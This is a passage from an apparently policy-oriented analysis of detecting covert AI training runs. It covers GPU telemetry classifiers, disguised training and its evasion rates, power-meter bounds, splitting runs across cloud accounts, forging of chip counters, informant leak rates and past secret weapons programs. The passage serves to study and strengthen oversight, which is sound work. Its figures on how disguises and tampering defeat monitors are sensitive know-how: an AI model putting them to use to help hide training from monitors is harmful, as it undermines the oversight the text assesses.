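In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and then work backward to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses a standard rule of 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token (a word or part of one). For a model with 405 billion parameters, that is 2.4 trillion FLOP per token in training, compared with about 0.8 trillion in inference.

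*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that no disguise can remove this threefold difference, because a model cannot learn without the backward pass. However, the difference holds only when training and inference process the same number of tokens. An inference service that processes three times as many tokens as a training run does the same amount of arithmetic, and monitors may not know how many tokens a chip has processed.

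Patterns over time are more useful for recognizing training. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic between servers in a large training cluster. Each chip communicates only with a fixed group of others, and every training step ends with a large exchange in which the chips combine their updates to the weights. This cycle repeats for the whole run. Inference activity depends on when users send requests, so idle periods and sudden changes in activity suggest inference. Scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining differ from AI work mainly in how much memory and power they use.

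A single snapshot is not enough to tell training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35%) had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

### From measurement to alarm

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works in four steps:

1. Once a second, software reads nine counters built into the chip. They cover processor and memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data transfer. Such readings are called telemetry.
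2. The software divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features of each window, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, estimates the probability that the window shows training.
4. If that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the software flags the window.

To identify a covert run from flagged windows, monitors would have to combine the flags from many windows and chips into one job, estimate the job's total FLOP, and check whether the developer had declared it. They would need that last check because the classifier would flag a registered run in the same way.

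### The telemetry study

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would need this kind of detection. He and Tajdari used nine Nvidia chip models from four generations, ranging from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-center chip. No test used more than eight chips at once.

| Workload | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Language models of up to 70 billion parameters, image classifiers |
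| Disguised training | 421 | 20 kinds of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

Across the whole collection, the classifier's sensitivity was 98.9% and its false-alarm rate was 3.06%, measured on 30-second windows. Its accuracy was 98.2%. These figures include disguised runs, but the classifier's training data usually included other runs with the same disguise.

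The classifier worked well on new chip models as long as its training data came from a variety of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised runs. A classifier trained on only one consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

Disguises reduced sensitivity by an amount that depended on what the classifier had learned from:

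| Classifier's training data | Share of disguised training detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workloads only | 0% to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| Ordinary workloads and the same kind of disguise | 100% |
| Ordinary workloads and other disguises; 18 kinds designed without access to the classifier's internals | 59% to 100%, average 95% |
| Ordinary workloads and other disguises; 2 kinds designed with that access | 43% and 87% |

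The 95% average weights every kind of disguise equally, but a covert developer would try to choose one that works. Baker and colleagues judge whole monitoring systems by their weakest part. By the same reasoning, the relevant figure here is closer to 59%, or 43% if the developer has obtained the classifier. An attacker with a copy of one version of the classifier evaded that version up to 94% of the time.

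The classifier did better on larger jobs, detecting at least 99.6% of unfamiliar disguised training that used several chips, probably because traffic between chips leaves additional signs. The 43% result came from a light form of fine-tuning, a much smaller task than training a large model from scratch. A covert run above a registration threshold would need many chips, so the multi-chip figure is more relevant. But the tests stopped at eight chips in one server, and none of the multi-chip disguises was designed with access to the classifier's internals.

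### Other measured classifiers

A second 2026 test, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used only a chip's power readings over time. Its classifier learned from training runs of Llama, a family of language models, and then measured how closely other workloads resembled them. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to Llama's, while inference and training an image classifier were further away. Training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The results are encouraging for models of similar design, but the experiment used a single chip and did not test attempts to disguise training.

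WAVE, a system from 2026, uses more detailed counters to identify different kinds of inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that it is 87% to 93% accurate but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a task that normally takes an hour would take at least 13 hours. A provider could use it for occasional checks but not for continuous monitoring.

The best result at a realistic scale comes from network traffic. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei Cloud, used records from network switches to identify which chips on a commercial platform belonged to the same training job. They report 100% accuracy from one minute of traffic, and one of their examples covers 2,880 chips. However, the platform was intended for training, and its users had no reason to hide it. The result shows that training jobs have a clear structure in network data, but it does not measure how often the method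 would detect disguised training or mistake inference for training.

### What a power meter can establish

An inspector could avoid relying on a chip's own counters by attaching a power meter to the cable that feeds the server. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation such a meter could rule out. It does not try to identify whether the computation is training.

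A meter shows total energy, but the energy per operation varies with the data and the number format. The declared work in their main example could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. An honest operator might be at the top of that range, so the inspector has to accept a high reading even if the declared work actually used less. The computation that could hide in this gap is at most

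(uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The chip's spare capacity sets a second limit, and the smaller of the two applies. Kimpson and colleagues measured the inputs on Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the result as a share of the chip's full capacity:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out |
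|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the chip's clock speed and memory use, and the energy of the declared work when re-run on the inspector's own hardware | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was busy throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. This figure is a worst case that may not be achievable, but in a direct test Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity without exceeding the energy an honest run could use. The lower figures depend on knowing the clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the declared work leaves the bound at about 1.

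At full capacity, the example cluster of 100,000 H100e can perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A share of 0.41 of that would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the example run, and even 0.059 would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold. These figures are only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and do not give a figure for a whole facility.

Power meters may be more valuable alongside telemetry. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on a desktop computer, ordinary AI and scientific workloads drew 68 to 80 watts more at the wall socket than the chip reported. Some disguises raised the difference to between 180 and 230 watts because they made other parts of the computer work harder, which the chip's counters did not register.

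### Runs split across cloud accounts

A developer who rents chips could divide a run into jobs that each stay below the registration threshold. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after "structuring", the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. The jobs might run one after another or at the same time, and might use several accounts or providers.

The proposed detection method has two stages. In the first, a cloud provider compares each job's total computation, speed and data rate between servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above any one counts as potential training. In the second stage, the monitors add up all of a customer's flagged jobs. They count simultaneous jobs together if the jobs exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined computation or speed is too high, the customer is referred for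 inspection.

The threshold for a single job has to be far below the legal one, or the pieces of a split training run would not be counted toward the total. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ per job, which 1,000 H100e would perform in 29 days. They would set the speed limit low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a leading model. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years requires about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 2,600 H100e at 40% utilization.

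Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments but report no experiments. They reason that splitting a run does not change its total computation, and that a disguise can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Parts that train at the same time must also exchange updates about as large as the model itself. Other researchers have cut this communication about 500-fold, but only for small models on four servers. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be detectable in larger runs. They acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts could train with almost no communication.

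These arguments for sensitivity are fairly strong if the organizational assumptions hold. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host such runs, that providers know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Such reporting exists only in part. Because the method adds up jobs by customer, any mistake about a customer's identity reduces the total it finds.

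The arguments are much less informative about false alarms. Running a popular chatbot can easily take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the first stage would flag many large inference services. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. Neither error rate is known without a test on real cloud records.

### Why laboratory accuracy is not coverage

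A classifier can only detect runs whose telemetry reaches it. In a hypothetical example, it supports 80% of the chips in known data centers, 90% of those chips supply trustworthy readings, and it detects 95% of the covert runs it observes. If covert runs were spread evenly over all the chips, it would detect 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68% of them. Such gaps exist in practice. For example, Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon use many of their own. A well-informed developer could choose unsupported chips, and the classifier would have no chance of detecting that run.

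The test workloads may also differ from real ones. Rahman and Tajdari designed both the disguises and the classifier. They note that they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, a common use of data centers. They also did not test disguises that rely on custom low-level software. Seferis and Fist point out that the workload records published by cloud companies do not represent the largest training runs. Nobody has published a test on thousands of chips that includes both disguised training and ordinary customers.

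Ordinary faults can cause gaps in the telemetry, so monitors will raise false alarms if they treat every gap as suspicious. But if they ignore gaps, they will miss any training that takes place during one.

The most serious difference is who controls the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips, including the H100. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this does not happen, and list three protections that would justify the assumption: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed readings, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant reading and verified monitoring software do not yet exist.

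The 98.9% sensitivity is therefore most relevant to a cloud provider that monitors its customers, since customers do not control the host computer. It is much weaker evidence about a company or government that runs its own data center. For that case, Monfared and colleagues propose sending a chip a timed calculation. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. They describe such measurements as indicators of activity and do not claim to prove what a chip is doing.

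### Repeated looks at the same run

Even a weak classifier could detect most long runs if each day gave it a fresh chance. With a 10% chance of detection per day and independent days, the probability of detecting the 29-day example run is

1 − 0.9²⁹ = 95%.

Half of these runs would be detected by the end of day 7, when the example cluster has performed 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the same 10% on the first day can lead to very different totals:

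| Why the chance is 10% on the first day | Detected within 29 days |
|---|---|
| Every run has an independent 10% chance each day | 95% |
| One run in five has a 50% chance each day, and the others are never detected | 20% |
| One run in ten is detected at once, and the others are never detected | 10% |

If the same disguise works every day, coverage stays near 10% no matter how long the run lasts. A one-day test cannot show whether a disguise would keep working, so testers would have to follow the same disguised job for several weeks.

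There is good reason to expect detection outcomes on different days to be dependent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, points out that a violator can rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and then use only the methods that proved reliable. More optimistically, the draft notes that a developer who must stay hidden has to evade detection every time. Applying several different checks to random samples would make that harder.

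Monitors could also store telemetry and re-examine it with later classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected every kind of disguise once it had learned from examples. If monitors discovered a new disguise next year, they could therefore train a classifier to detect runs that used it this year, provided the stored readings are genuine. These detections would count toward coverage within two years but would come too late to stop the runs.

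Dependence also affects false alarms. A chip produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an innocent job on that chip would have about 88 flagged windows a day, so monitors cannot treat one flagged window as an alarm. They could instead raise an alarm only when more than half of a day's windows are flagged. That would remove almost all false alarms if the errors were independent, but an unusual scientific program that resembles training in one window may do so all day.

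### False alarms at a large provider

If a cloud provider runs 50,000 innocent jobs a month, a false-alarm rate of 1% per job produces 500 false alarms a month. Checking them would take about 24 full-time analysts if each alarm took one working day. Nearly all of the provider's alarms would be false because covert runs are so rare.

Looking only at large jobs greatly reduces the number of false alarms. At 40% utilization, the world's roughly 20 million H100e can perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 29 days, enough for at most 200 jobs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1% false-alarm rate would therefore produce at most two false alarms worldwide at that size. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the single-job threshold that Seferis and Fist suggest, the maximum rises to 20,000 jobs and 200 false alarms. At 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft treaty, it rises to 2 million jobs and 20,000 false alarms.

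Frequent false alarms might also teach inspectors to ignore flags, as they can in computer security, though nobody appears to have measured this among people who monitor AI training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related danger for treaties. An agreement will soon collapse if a government treats every technical fault as a violation, but verification will deter violators less if they can dismiss every anomaly as a fault.

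The draft proposes identifying typical false alarms through testing before the system goes into use. The parties would also agree in advance on steps that disclose progressively more information and end with a decision on whether an error or a violation caused the alarm. Seferis and Fist reply that few companies can afford the largest runs, so extra inspections would cost little. This is convincing at 10²⁶ FLOP but less so at lower compute thresholds. Monitors could also raise the alarm threshold, as Rahman and Tajdari note, but they would then miss more undeclared runs.

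Easier ways to check an alarm would reduce that tradeoff. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of recent workshop papers describes a method for reproducing the results of AI inference exactly, even on different hardware, if the auditor knows enough about the original setup. If an operator were accused of undeclared training, the auditor could re-run a random sample of its declared inference and inspect more closely if the results didn't match. Matching results would confirm that the sampled work took place, but the chips might still have had time for other work.

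## Informants, intelligence and the record of past secret programs

A developer that controls its own computers may be able to falsify the data they report, but it still needs people to build and run them, and any of those people might reveal the project. To treat informants as a means of detection, analysts have to estimate how many people know about a project, how likely each is to reveal it, and whether anyone acts on what they reveal.

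### Who knows about a covert project

A covert project needs engineers to train the model, builders and electricians to fit out the site, suppliers to deliver chips and cooling equipment, and someone to pay for it. Wasil and colleagues also count local residents as possible informants. Many of these people would know about only part of the project. An electrician may know that a building draws 100 MW without knowing why, but the power draw alone is useful to monitors looking for undeclared data centers.

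Hiring exposes a project to people outside it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. The figure could be as low as a few thousand if it counts only the technical staff of the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it counts all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. If a project hired 200 people from a field of 20,000 (invented figures), 1% of the field would change jobs, and their former colleagues might notice. Anyone who turned down an offer would also know something about the project.

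The same paper suggests that intelligence agencies could look for hiring and chip rentals in financial records, intercept communications, and talk to researchers and people close to them. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find documents even if nobody talks.

### From headcount to a detection hazard

Suppose that N people know about a project and that each has a probability p of revealing it in any one year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so within the year is

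1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is small, this corresponds to a detection hazard of about Np a year, which analysts can add to the hazards from other independent sensors. The result depends heavily on p:

| Leaks per person per year | 50 insiders | 500 insiders | 5,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 per million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 245 per million | 1.2% | 12% | 71% |
| 1 per thousand | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

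The lower two rates in the table are published estimates and the highest is invented. For a two-year project with 500 insiders, the chance of a leak is 0.4% at the lowest rate and 63% at the highest. So even an analyst who knew the exact headcount would know very little about coverage without a good estimate of p.

It is also doubtful that insiders at one project act independently. They share an employer, security rules and often loyalties, so p may be low for all of them at once. An average over many projects would then be misleading about any one of them.

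### Where four per million comes from

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, derived both published rates from three American secrets. He wanted to test whether a large hoax, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden.

| Secret | People involved (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM program of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
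| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backward to p. He then used the lowest of the three rates for his main results, to favor the conspirators.

The headcounts are the weakest input. For PRISM, Grimes used the agency's entire staff but acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about it. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the same calculation gives 409 leaks per million people a year, and the chance of a leak among 500 insiders would be 18% a year instead of 0.2%.

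Analysts therefore have to apply a rate to the same kind of group it was measured on. A rate per employee of a whole agency should be multiplied by the whole staff of another agency. Multiplying it by only the number of people who know a secret, as in the 0.2% figure, probably gives a result that is much too low.

The inflated headcounts push the estimated rate down, but the choice of cases pushes it up. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that did not. A sample of exposed secrets overstates how often people reveal them. Because the two biases work in opposite directions, the 4.09 figure is neither a safe minimum nor a safe maximum for AI projects.

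The reader comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) showed that the original formula fails when the number of insiders shrinks, because it makes the total chance of exposure fall over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. This error does not affect the results for a constant headcount, including the three rates. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) adds up the hazard over time, which is the correct method for a changing headcount, but reuses the 2016 rate without new cases to support it.

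The other problem affects large groups. Grimes takes the yearly probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and uses it as a hazard, so that the chance of exposure within t years is

1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

For 500 insiders and a leak rate of one per thousand people per year, this formula gives a 33% chance of exposure in the first year instead of 39%. The gap widens with headcount because the formula uses a probability, which cannot exceed 1, in place of a hazard, which can. This caps the chance of exposure in any year at 63%, even for a secret known to a million people. The difference is negligible for small groups at low rates, and for most AI projects the uncertainty in p matters far more.

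### A leak has to be believed

The model assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen gives several counterexamples, including two from the cases used to estimate the rates. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. The surveillance was acknowledged only after Edward Snowden released documents in 2013. In the Tuskegee case, researchers had published results in medical journals for years, and Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to draw attention to the study before he succeeded in 1972.

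A better estimate of the hazard is therefore the leak rate multiplied by the probability that the right people hear the leak, believe it and investigate it. If one leak in three leads to an investigation (an invented share), a project with 500 insiders and one leak per thousand insiders per year has a 15% chance of being exposed within a year, compared with a 39% chance of any leak.

Monitors may be easier to convince than the public. A government can check a tip against satellite images or chip records that journalists do not have, and it can act without proving its case publicly. It can also recruit informants. Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, so it does not cover most intelligence work.

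### How long past programs stayed hidden

Past weapons programs provide a rough check on these calculations. The dates below are approximate and come from general historical accounts, which differ on some of them.

| Program | Work began | A foreign government knew | The public knew | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1942 | By 1943 | 1945 | Soviet spies; the US government told the public after using the bomb |
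| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network | 1973 | 1989 | 1992 | A scientist who defected to Britain |
| Secret uranium enrichment in Iraq | 1981 | 1991 | 1991 | A defector, and inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | By 2002 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 2007–2008 | Photographs from inside the building, obtained by Israel |
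| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | By 2009 | 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |

Spies or defectors were central to at least three of the six discoveries. In Syria, American analysts had already seen the building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was for until photographs taken inside showed a reactor. Monitors could face the same difficulty with a data center in an ordinary industrial building, which they could locate by satellite but only identify with help from someone who had been inside.

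The six programs stayed hidden from foreign governments for about 1, 16, 10, 2, 6 and 3 years, with a median of 4.5. If the hazard was constant and the same for all of them, the best estimate is the number of detections divided by the total years in hiding:

6 ÷ 38 = 0.16 a year

At that rate, monitors would find 27% of two-year projects and about 1% of 29-day training runs that needed no preparation.

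### Three biases in the record

The most serious bias is survivorship bias, because the table omits programs that nobody found. If two more programs had each run for 20 years and ended undiscovered, the hazard would be 6 ÷ 78 = 0.08 a year, and the share of two-year projects found would drop from 27% to 14%. Historians cannot tell how many programs are missing, if any.

Survivorship bias also makes detection appear to have become faster. The programs in Iran and Syria, which began after 1999, took an average of under four years to find, compared with 13 for Biopreparat and Iraq. Better satellites and stronger inspections may explain part of the difference. But a program that began in 2001 and takes 30 years to find cannot be in the record yet, so the recent cases on record are necessarily ones that were found quickly.

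The true times to detection may also be shorter than those in the table, because governments often keep a discovery secret to protect their sources or to learn more. Western officials said they had watched Fordow for years before they revealed it, and Soviet intelligence knew of the Manhattan Project long before the American public did. The times also depend on what counts as knowing about a program. American suspicions about Soviet biological weapons grew after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Treating 1979 as the detection date would cut the time for Biopreparat from 16 years to 6 and raise the overall hazard to 0.21.

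The cases also differ in what was at stake and who was looking. Israel had strong reasons to watch Syria, while the Soviet Union was a closed country with a huge military industry in which to hide a program. An average hazard rate across such cases may not fit any of them. The six cases are well-known examples, not a random sample, so selection would remain a problem even after a perfect correction for undiscovered programs.

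### A false alarm in Iraq

Intelligence agencies can also conclude that a program exists when it does not. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons. Some of the evidence came from an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. After the invasion, search teams found neither the laboratories nor an active weapons program, and Curveball later admitted that he had invented the story.

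The mistake arose partly because analysts had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and some of them now interpreted missing evidence as a sign of concealment. If analysts reason this way, a search that finds nothing can never lower the estimated probability of a program, no matter how much the search covers.

Repeated reports create a similar problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country in 1,000 has a covert project, and that an informant reports a project in half of the countries that have one and in 1% of those that do not. By Bayes' rule, a single report raises the probability of a project from 0.1% to about 5%. A second, independent report raises it to about 71%. If the second report comes from the same informant through another agency, the probability stays at about 5%. Agencies that hide their sources' identities from each other may not realize that both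 reports came from one person.

False alarms from people are harder to measure than those from satellites. Analysts can run an image classifier on thousands of innocent buildings and count how many it flags, but they have no comparable way to test how often people would report innocent activity.

### What carries over to AI projects

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Even at 4.09 leaks per million people a year, a workforce of that size would have a 79% chance of at least one leak in three years. Soviet intelligence learned of the project even though most of the workers did not know what they were building. The American public had to wait for the government, which published an official history on August 11, 1945, five days after it dropped the first bomb, according to *Nuclear Espionage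 and AI Governance*. Foreign intelligence detected the project by the deadline that would matter for a covert training run, but public exposure came too late.

A covert AI project might involve hundreds of people, which would reduce the hazard from leaks roughly in proportion. That headcount could also fall over time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a growing share of AI research, possibly all of it, and that a project would then need computing capacity but few or no human experts. Builders and suppliers would still know about the site, though there would be fewer of them if the project used an existing data center.

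A project's duration matters just as much. The weapons programs in the table ran for years, and most needed large new plants. An AI project that includes 18 to 30 months of construction gives informants a similar amount of time to come forward. A training run in an existing building may end before an informant decides to talk, although the people involved can still report it afterward.

Nuclear programs and AI training differ more in their physical traces. Nuclear plants can release gases and particles that few other activities produce. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) reports an earlier finding that air sampling had the highest chance of detection per sample among the environmental methods considered. Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel are easier to detect than most other nuclear activities, and centrifuge plants for enriching uranium are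 the hardest. Data centers give off heat, but so do many other buildings, so centrifuge plants are the closer comparison. Foreign governments learned of the centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow within a few years. This is mildly encouraging for AI monitoring, though it leaves out any centrifuge plants that remain unknown.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, because data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. AI research here includes small experiments as well as large training runs. An analysis cited in the paper found that around half of the innovations in two recent language models needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop. A covert run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs far more hardware, so it should be easier to detect than the research behind it.

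*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical intelligence cheap while filling the information environment with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where an opponent's officers will operate, which could make human sources harder to recruit and meet.

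### Mechanisms for exposing covert projects

The 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* fall into four groups: eight for covert projects, twelve for declared organizations, five for declared chips and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The eight for covert projects rely mainly on people. The paper lists them in order of priority and gives these precedents:

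| Mechanism | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Channels, rewards and protection for whistleblowers | The US program for reporting securities fraud |
| Intelligence on organizations already under suspicion | Ordinary intelligence work |
| Intelligence searches for unknown projects | Past searches for secret weapons programs |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Inspectors' right to interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
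| International search warrants and inspections | Short-notice "challenge" inspections under the same convention |
| Orders from leaders to comply and report violations | A 1973 order by the director of the CIA |
| Polygraphs and other lie detection | Screening of CIA and National Security Agency staff |
| Sting operations | Police work against drugs, terrorism and weapons procurement |

The order reflects an informal judgment of costs and benefits, and the paper gives no detection rate for any of the eight. No state has yet used its right to a challenge inspection, so that precedent provides no evidence of how well such inspections work. The paper also notes, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools. It argues that weak signals still have some value because they could prompt an investigation.

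Whistleblower programs have the longest record of results. The American securities program pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The firm settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

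These sums show that insiders come forward with valuable information, but they do not measure sensitivity. Measuring it would require knowing how many frauds had insiders who stayed silent, and how many successful informants would have spoken without a reward. Neither work reports a measured effect of whistleblower protection on the detection of secret government projects, which are a harder target than companies subject to American law.

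There is still reason to expect that protecting and rewarding informants would have an effect. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes what the philosopher Charles Pigden calls "defectibility": a secret is more likely to come out when an insider has little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. Anonymous channels and legal protection reduce what the insider could lose, and payments increase what they could gain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which could matter more than money to someone who works for a hostile government. A reward fund would need its own budget, since a covert state project may never pay a penalty that could fund the rewards.

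Suppose that such measures tripled the leak rate from 100 to 300 per million insiders a year (invented figures). For a project with 500 insiders, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 5% to 14%. But rewards can attract mistaken and fabricated reports, which could delay the investigation of true ones if investigators already have a backlog.

Wasil and colleagues warn that incentives may fail if a determined violator prevents employees from contacting the authorities. They suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to initiate contact. This could help at declared companies, where inspectors know whom to interview. At a hidden site, inspectors would first need other evidence that the project exists.

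## What the estimates assume about covert developers

The chance that an informant exposes a project depends on how many people the developer hires and how long they work. The chance of detection through satellite searches, electricity data or chip records depends on similar facts about the developer. Nobody has a sample of real covert runs that would supply these facts, so every estimate of coverage has to assume them.

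In an earlier example, a developer spends 18 months building a data center, with a detection hazard of 0.6 a year, and three months training a model there, with a hazard of 0.4 a year. Monitors have a 63% chance of discovering the project. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much the assumptions matter. All its numbers are invented.

| Changed assumption | Hazard × time, summed | Chance of discovery |
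|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 63% |
| The developer is a state that refuses inspections, which removes two-thirds of both hazards | 0.33 | 28% |
| The project has twice as many chips, which doubles both hazards | 2.0 | 86% |
| The developer uses an existing building | 0.1 | 10% |
| Half of the construction takes place before monitoring begins | 0.55 | 42% |
| Training lasts a year | 1.3 | 73% |
| The developer knows how the sensors work, which halves both hazards | 0.5 | 39% |

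The table leaves out the number of sites, because it can move coverage in either direction.

### Companies, criminal groups and states

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The IAEA checks that states' civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, while states check each other under arms control treaties. Similarly, a government monitoring AI may look for unregistered runs by companies on its own territory, or for a secret project run by another government.

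Companies are probably the easiest covert developers to catch. According to Scher and colleagues, a government can, within its own borders, make owners report their chips, examine distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, and send the police if it suspects concealment. There are also few companies to watch, since only about a dozen own data centers that could supply the computation for a leading model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

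A criminal group has no government to protect it, but it probably has less money than a state, so its runs would be smaller and harder to see from outside. There is little evidence about what such groups could do. Smuggling suggests that private traders can obtain many chips, but estimates of how many vary widely, and operating chips as one cluster is much harder than obtaining them.

Secret projects run by states are the hardest to detect, because the state controls the police, the utilities and the records. Suppose that three independent sensors detect 50%, 40% and 30% of company projects, or 79% together. If the second and third depend on utility data and site visits that a suspected state refuses to allow, only the first still works there, and it detects 50% of that state's projects. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but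 that governments might build them once they recognized the strategic importance of advanced AI.

### Better algorithms shrink the run that matters

Registration thresholds are set in FLOP, but governments mostly care about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling each year to about a third of the previous year's level, the cluster size that monitors must be able to find shrinks at the same rate.

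Take the invented sensor that detects half of all clusters at 50,000 H100e, with a steepness of k = 1.5. If training time stays the same, its chance of detecting a cluster that trains an equally capable model falls quickly:

| Years from now | Cluster needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 H100e | 74% |
| 1 | 33,000 H100e | 35% |
| 2 | 11,000 H100e | 9% |
| 3 | 3,700 H100e | 2% |

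Sensors that detect power use become less effective even faster. If performance per watt also rises 1.6-fold a year, the power needed for a given capability falls 4.8-fold a year. In two years, a cluster drawing about 6 MW would then match one that draws 130 MW today.

Software might improve more slowly under a treaty that restricts AI research. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes it would then improve by 50% a year. At that rate, the cluster needed after two years is 44,000 H100e, and the sensor's chance of detecting it is 46% instead of 9%. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress at once, and monitors might have no warning of the next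 such jump.

By contrast, a developer that wants to match the world's best models needs more compute each year. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. Monitoring could therefore cover a growing share of attempts to reach the frontier but a shrinking share of attempts to reach today's level of capability. An estimate has to specify which kind of attempt it is about.

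### Preparation and duration

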